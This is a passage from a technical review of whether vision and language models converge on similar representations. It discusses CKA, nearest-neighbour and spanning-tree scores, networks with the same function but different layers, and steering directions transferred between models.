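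You et al. also compared 204 pairs of models on the same 1,024 image–text pairs. After calibration, every pair of models shared more neighbours and more tree links than expected by chance. Both scores generally rose with model size, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You et al. conclude that the models converge on global as well as local relations.

This very high correlation could instead mean that the two scores measure nearly the same thing. The minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Two items that are each other's nearest neighbour share a link, so at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links must join an item to its nearest neighbour. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links needn't be long, and call the tree global because it has to connect all the items. But two models could share many short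 links and disagree about how the clusters are arranged. A stricter test would compare only the links that don't join near neighbours.

To add distances, You and colleagues keep the same neighbours and links but give each shared one a weight between 0 and 1. After putting the distances in both models on a common scale, the weight is

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{t}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two models' distances for the same pair of items and $t$ is the tolerance. The table shows how much of the original score remains as the tolerance falls, averaged over the 204 pairs of models. The second column gives the weight of a pair of items whose distances differ by 10 per cent.

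| Tolerance $t$ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last row looks dramatic because a tolerance of 0.01 treats a difference of 10 per cent as almost complete disagreement. The neighbour column is roughly what we would expect if the distances between shared neighbours differed by about 18 per cent on average, with small differences more common than large ones. This estimate is rough because the scores are calibrated. It suggests that where the models agree on neighbours, their distances are similar but not equal.

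You and colleagues recognize that a stricter tolerance must lower the scores, so they put more weight on the trend with model size. As the tolerance fell, the scores rose less consistently with model size within each family, both for neighbours and for tree links. They measured this with rank correlations, which wouldn't change if every score shrank by the same factor. The local and global results diverged only at very strict tolerances. At $t=0.0001$, 89.7 per cent of the model pairs still had a significant neighbour score, but only 40.2 per cent had a significant tree score. The pattern was similar when they compared video and text models, and when they replaced ordinary distances with ones adapted to the local shape of the data.

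In both studies, then, neighbours match across modalities, this match improves with capability, and exact distances match less well. The weaker match in distances is a difficulty for the Indra hypothesis if it claims that the lists of distances converge. The studies reach different conclusions about whether the shared structure extends beyond neighbourhoods, and the spanning tree doesn't settle this because so many of its links are local. Gröger and colleagues leave open why neighbourhoods would converge when the overall geometry does not.

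It is also uncertain whether the structure of the world causes the match. Some of the vision models had learned from language. CLIP, for example, learned from images with captions, so its agreement with language models is partly a result of its training. Training on language can't be the whole explanation, because You and colleagues found the same trend in MAE and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions or labels. The choice of test items may matter more, since two models can agree on many neighbours just by sorting a varied collection into topics. Testing the models on pairs from a single narrow category, as in the dog-breed study, would show whether they also agree on finer distinctions within a topic.

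Even if the models agreed on fine details, these experiments would not show why, because they compare existing models that differ in size, training data and quality all at once. A more direct test would train image and text models on data about the same things, then replace part of the text with material about other things. If the models are similar because their data describe the same world, similarity should fall as the overlap shrinks, even when the models stay equally good at their own tasks.

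## Whether similar representations mean the same computation

Even if image and text models represented fine details similarly, they might use those representations differently. Two networks can hold the same information in a layer but use different parts of it. They can also give the same answers even when their layers hold very different information.

The views in the earlier sections lead to different predictions about whether similar representations mean the same computation. If the measure and the test inputs produce most of the similarity, scores can rise or fall without a change in behaviour. If two networks are naturally isomorphic, with the translations fixed at both ends, changing an activation in one network should have the same effect as the translated change in the other. The identifiability theorems show that equal output probabilities imply linearly related last layers, but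 they don't show the converse. Under accounts based on learning dynamics, networks that were trained differently can behave alike and still differ inside. If networks converge on the structure of the task or the world, they should be most alike on the problems they solve.

### The same function with different layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far function and representation can vary independently in two-layer linear networks. As a small example of the main idea, suppose the inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ are (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1), and three networks process them as follows.

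| Network | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| E | $x_1$ and 0 | $x_1$ |
| F | $x_1$ and $3x_2$ | $x_1$ |
| G | $x_1$ and $3x_2$ | $x_2$ |

E and F give the same output for every possible input, but the CKA between their hidden layers is $1/\sqrt{82}$, or about 0.11, because most of the variance in F's layer comes from a signal that doesn't affect its output. F and G have identical hidden layers and a CKA of 1, but give different outputs for two of the four inputs.

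Braun and colleagues describe every set of weights that solves a given task. An optimal network can apply any invertible linear map to the part of the input it needs. It can also carry irrelevant parts of the input in its hidden layer, as long as the output weights ignore them or cancel them out. In one task, placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues could therefore choose optimal weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant.

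This freedom also affects linear regression, which neuroscientists often use to judge whether two systems process information alike. Regression can predict E's hidden layer from F's, but not the reverse. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the fit depended mainly on whether the networks carried irrelevant inputs, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

They then asked what would force networks with the same function to have the same table of dot products. Robustness to noise in the weights does, but accuracy on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't, since E and F agree on every input. If we add independent noise of variance $s^2$ to each output weight, the output for an input with hidden activations $h$ gains an error of variance $s^2\lVert h\rVert^2$. This is $s^2$ for E and $10s^2$ for F, so F's useless unit makes it more sensitive to this noise.

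For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that all the solutions most robust to weight noise have the same table of dot products, and so a CKA of 1 with each other. The solutions with the smallest weights also share a table, but it can be a different one. When the inputs are correlated, the table for the smallest weights mixes the similarities among inputs with those among targets, while the table for the most robust solutions follows the targets. Two networks could therefore compute the same function and still have a CKA below 1, if one has the smallest weights and the other is the most robust to weight noise.

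Braun and colleagues found similar effects in ReLU networks trained on MNIST. They rescaled units, duplicated them or added idle ones, without changing what the networks computed. Adding noise to the weights then raised the test error faster than in the original networks, though duplicating units had a smaller effect because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

The theorems cover every solution, including ones that training from small starting weights would never reach. The function alone would allow almost any layer, so if trained networks with the same function have similar layers, part of the explanation must be how they were trained.

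### The same digits in a different order

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether ordinary training leaves such differences. In each of 20 pairs, two small convolutional networks started from identical weights. One trained on the handwritten digits 0–4 for ten epochs and then on 5–9 for ten more, while the other trained on the two groups in reverse. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same order. Networks tend to forget old digits when they train on new ones, so without this last phase the comparison would mostly have measured what each network had forgotten.

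Mutlu compared each pair at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen pairs reached this point within 10,000 training steps. The "history score" is 1 minus the average linear CKA of the second convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. It averaged 0.139 for the matched pairs, or a CKA of about 0.86.

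A score of 0 means perfect agreement, which is a very strict baseline. The two networks share their starting weights and final training data, so they would be identical if they also had the same early training. Any change to the early phases, even a different shuffle of the images, could produce a positive score. To attribute the 0.139 to task order, we would need to compare it with scores from pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but saw the images in a different sequence. If those pairs also scored about 0.14, task order would have no special effect.

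The networks' behaviour didn't fully match either. At the matched checkpoints, they gave different answers for 3.06 per cent of the images, which is close to the maximum for networks this accurate, because two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong. After 10,000 steps, the average accuracies over all 20 pairs were 98.60 and 98.48 per cent, so the error rates add up to about 2.9 per cent, and the networks disagreed on 2.74 per cent. If all these figures refer to the same images, the networks hardly ever made the same mistake. The experiment therefore shows different representations in networks with nearly equal accuracy, which is a weaker result than different representations with the same behaviour.

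The difference persisted with longer training. In five pairs trained for 50,000 steps, the score was 0.190, compared with 0.153 at 10,000 steps, though five pairs are too few to establish that it grows. The score was 0.162 in another experiment in which the two early tasks were upright and rotated versions of all ten digits, so the effect doesn't require the networks to learn separate sets of labels. New linear classifiers trained on each network's fully connected layer performed about equally well with 500 labelled images per digit. As with F and E, the layers differed in geometry but both contained the information the task required.

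Mutlu used no weight decay, so the final phase had no explicit pressure towards small weights. If Braun and colleagues' result carries over to these networks, adding weight decay or weight noise to that phase should lower the score. Switching from ordinary to leaky ReLUs may already have lowered it. At the same learning rate, the average score after 50,000 steps was 0.155 with ordinary ReLUs and 0.115 with leaky ReLUs, and disagreement fell from 2.56 to 1.44 per cent. The drop in the score wasn't statistically significant, but it occurred in all five pairs.

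### Similar layers before an answer

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for the opposite case, where representations are similar but behaviour differs. They gave 16 language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They found the first layer in each model at which a linear classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, and treated this layer as the point of decision. Linear CKA between pairs of the 14 smaller models averaged 0.875 before the decision and 0.274 after it. The difference was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

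The paper calls this a "generation gap" and concludes that the models encode a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. All the activations come from the last token of the input, before the model has written anything, so the gap can't come from comparing different generated texts. But the late layers at that token prepare the first token of the answer. If one model usually begins with "The" and another with "To", their late layers may differ even if they solve the problem in the same way. Repeating the comparison on problems where both models begin with the same token would help check this.

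The similarity measure is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap between stages. Usama and Chang confirmed some of their other results with nearest neighbours and SVCCA, but they report this gap only in CKA, which a few directions or inputs can dominate. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision. The drop might be confined to the last few layers, or the post-decision layers of different models might not line up, since the decision point varies in depth.

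They also report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, where each token has a fixed list of numbers, and attribute this to the models' different vocabularies. This result should be interpreted cautiously. If every prompt ended with the same token, the layer's output would be identical for all problems. Centering would then leave only zeros, and the score would contain no information about similarity.

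The high score of 0.875 before the decision isn't clear evidence of shared understanding either. Untrained versions of the models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. The models' architecture and inputs alone can therefore produce a similarly high score, although these averages may cover different layers from the 0.875.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models are most alike where they succeed, and overall found the opposite. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Nearest neighbours showed the same pattern. Both results count against a simple version of the Platonic hypothesis. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike.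 Their explanation resembles the contravariance principle, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

They also argue that the models barely use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict one model's success from its activations was right 66 per cent of the time on other models, slightly above the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent in a larger test. But a direction that predicts success might only indicate how hard a question is, in which case we wouldn't expect removing it to change many answers.

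### Two ways of counting

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) provides a clearer case of similar layers used differently. Small networks read a sequence with up to 20 marked items and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. Some were gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that carry the count forward from step to step. Others were two-layer transformers, which can look back at the whole sequence. According to earlier work that Grant cites, these transformers recompute the count at every step.

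Grant's method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the information the network uses to answer into a few coordinates. It then copies those coordinates from one network into the other and checks whether the receiving network continues from the copied count. The copying has to work in both directions, and the score is the accuracy in the worse direction. This is stricter than stitching, which needs to work in only one direction and can draw on information that the first network doesn't use.

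GRUs trained from different seeds could exchange counts in this way. Exchanges between the hidden states of GRUs and transformers worked poorly, even though CKA and RSA suggested greater similarity. If a transformer recalculates the count at the next step, replacing the current one has little lasting effect. Like F and G, the networks contain similar information but use it differently. The networks were small and Grant used only two seeds for most comparisons, but the results still show that a high CKA between successful networks doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism.

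### Comparing families of networks

Comparing whole families of networks may work better than comparing single ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two algorithms as equivalent if the same networks can implement both. To test two models, Sun and Toneva alter parts of each model that don't affect its answers, then check whether the model is closer to its own altered version than to the other model. They measure closeness by how well linear maps relate the models' activations. Their score, called congruity, is 1 if a model is closer to its own altered version about half the time, as should happen when both models use the same algorithm, and 0 if this is always the case.

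They calibrated the measure on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The transformers had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers for six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted its entries, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting. In this test, comparing representations helped distinguish algorithms that were similarly accurate.

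On the task of naming the recipient in a sentence, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different mechanisms in the two families. But the families also differ in training data and design, which could lower congruity even if the mechanisms were the same.

Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect representation and algorithm in both directions. In one, the distance between two algorithms is at most the distance between the models' representations plus several other terms, including how much the implementations of each algorithm can vary. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, this variation can be very large unless something keeps the weights small, so the bound doesn't rule out very different algorithms even when the representations match. The bounds also become loose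 unless a linear map can roughly predict the output from every layer compared, which is unlikely for the early layers of most networks.

### Changing the same direction in two networks

A more direct test is to change matching directions in both networks and compare the effects. In the small example, adding 1 to the first hidden unit raises the output by 1 in E and F but has no effect in G. So E and F use this unit in the same way, even though their CKA is 0.11, and F and G use it differently, even though their CKA is 1.

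For trained networks, the test needs a rule for when two effects count as the same. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) gives one for features from two sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Two matched features pass if the error between the effects of removing each one is at most 0.25. An effect in the right direction but half as large just passes. Both autoencoders describe the same layer of one network, but the rule would also work for two networks. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds controls for directions mapped from one model to another. A mapped direction counts as specific only if a random direction, an orthogonal one, and one from the wrong layer or source each have less than half its effect.

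Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, come closest to the test this question needs. For each word, they calculate the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts, and let $u$ be the word's vector in the output layer. The direction is then

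$$v=J^\top u$$

and a small change $\delta$ to the activations raises the word's score by about $v^\top\delta$. These directions describe how later layers use the activations, which an ordinary comparison of activations leaves out.

One study compared the directions for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. Between families, CKA with a correction for small samples rose from 0.50 in the first block to 0.78 in late layers. It was 0.64 for the output vectors alone, so the layers in between added to the agreement. With the words shuffled, it was 0.002. Two models that compute the same function wouldn't necessarily agree like this, because an invertible change to one layer can alter the angles between the directions even if the next layer undoes the change.

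Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between pairs of language models on 6,000 words and used it to map the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. Adding a mapped direction to the second model's activations made that model more likely to produce the corresponding word. The rotation achieved 92 per cent of the effect of the best linear map, which could also stretch and shear.

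The method also worked between text and images. They took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" from a Llama model trained only on text and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Adding the rotated difference to the activations for a photograph of a dog changed the model's answer to "elephant". Qwen3-VL had learned from images together with text, so they repeated the test with image classifiers trained only on photographs and class labels. After fitting a rotation on some of the classes, they could steer the classifiers towards other classes with directions from language models, and steer language models with directions from the classifiers.

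This is good evidence that different models share some of the structure that affects their outputs, because the test used new words and changed what the models did. But the method defines each direction by the word it promotes, so a match shows only that two models can be pushed towards "elephant" in corresponding ways. They may still recognise elephants by different steps. The method also describes the average effect of small changes, whereas a model's reasoning on one problem may depend on large changes specific to that problem.

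### How much similarity is enough

Other attempts to move activations between models have had mixed results. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used a linear map fitted on output vectors to transfer steering directions between Llama 3 models of different sizes, and between GPT-2 models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used affine maps to steer large models with directions from small ones, but cites another study in which such maps gave mixed or negative results. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), a linear map between two Pythia models failed when the translated activations replaced the receiving model's own.

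These results may be compatible, because replacement is a much harder test than steering. Steering adds one direction and leaves the rest of the receiving model's activations in place, whereas a replacement has to supply everything the later layers need. Two models could therefore share enough directions for steering but not for one to take over the other's computation.

Some uses of similar representations don't require a shared computation. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single set of features for four language models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The shared features explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate autoencoders did, and descriptions of the features carried over between models. Part of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards using one model's features to reconstruct another's activations. But whether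 the agreement existed before this training matters little to someone who wants to label features once and reuse the labels.

To decide whether similarity indicates a shared mechanism, researchers would need to match directions by their activations, without using the outputs. They could do this in the middle layers of networks whose algorithms they know, such as Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting transformers, and then change the matched directions in both networks. If representation reflects computation, the changes should have the same effects in pairs with a high CKA, but different effects when one network sorts and the other counts. Comparing pairs trained with and without weight decay would also test Braun and colleagues' suggestion that pressure towards small weights links representation to computation.
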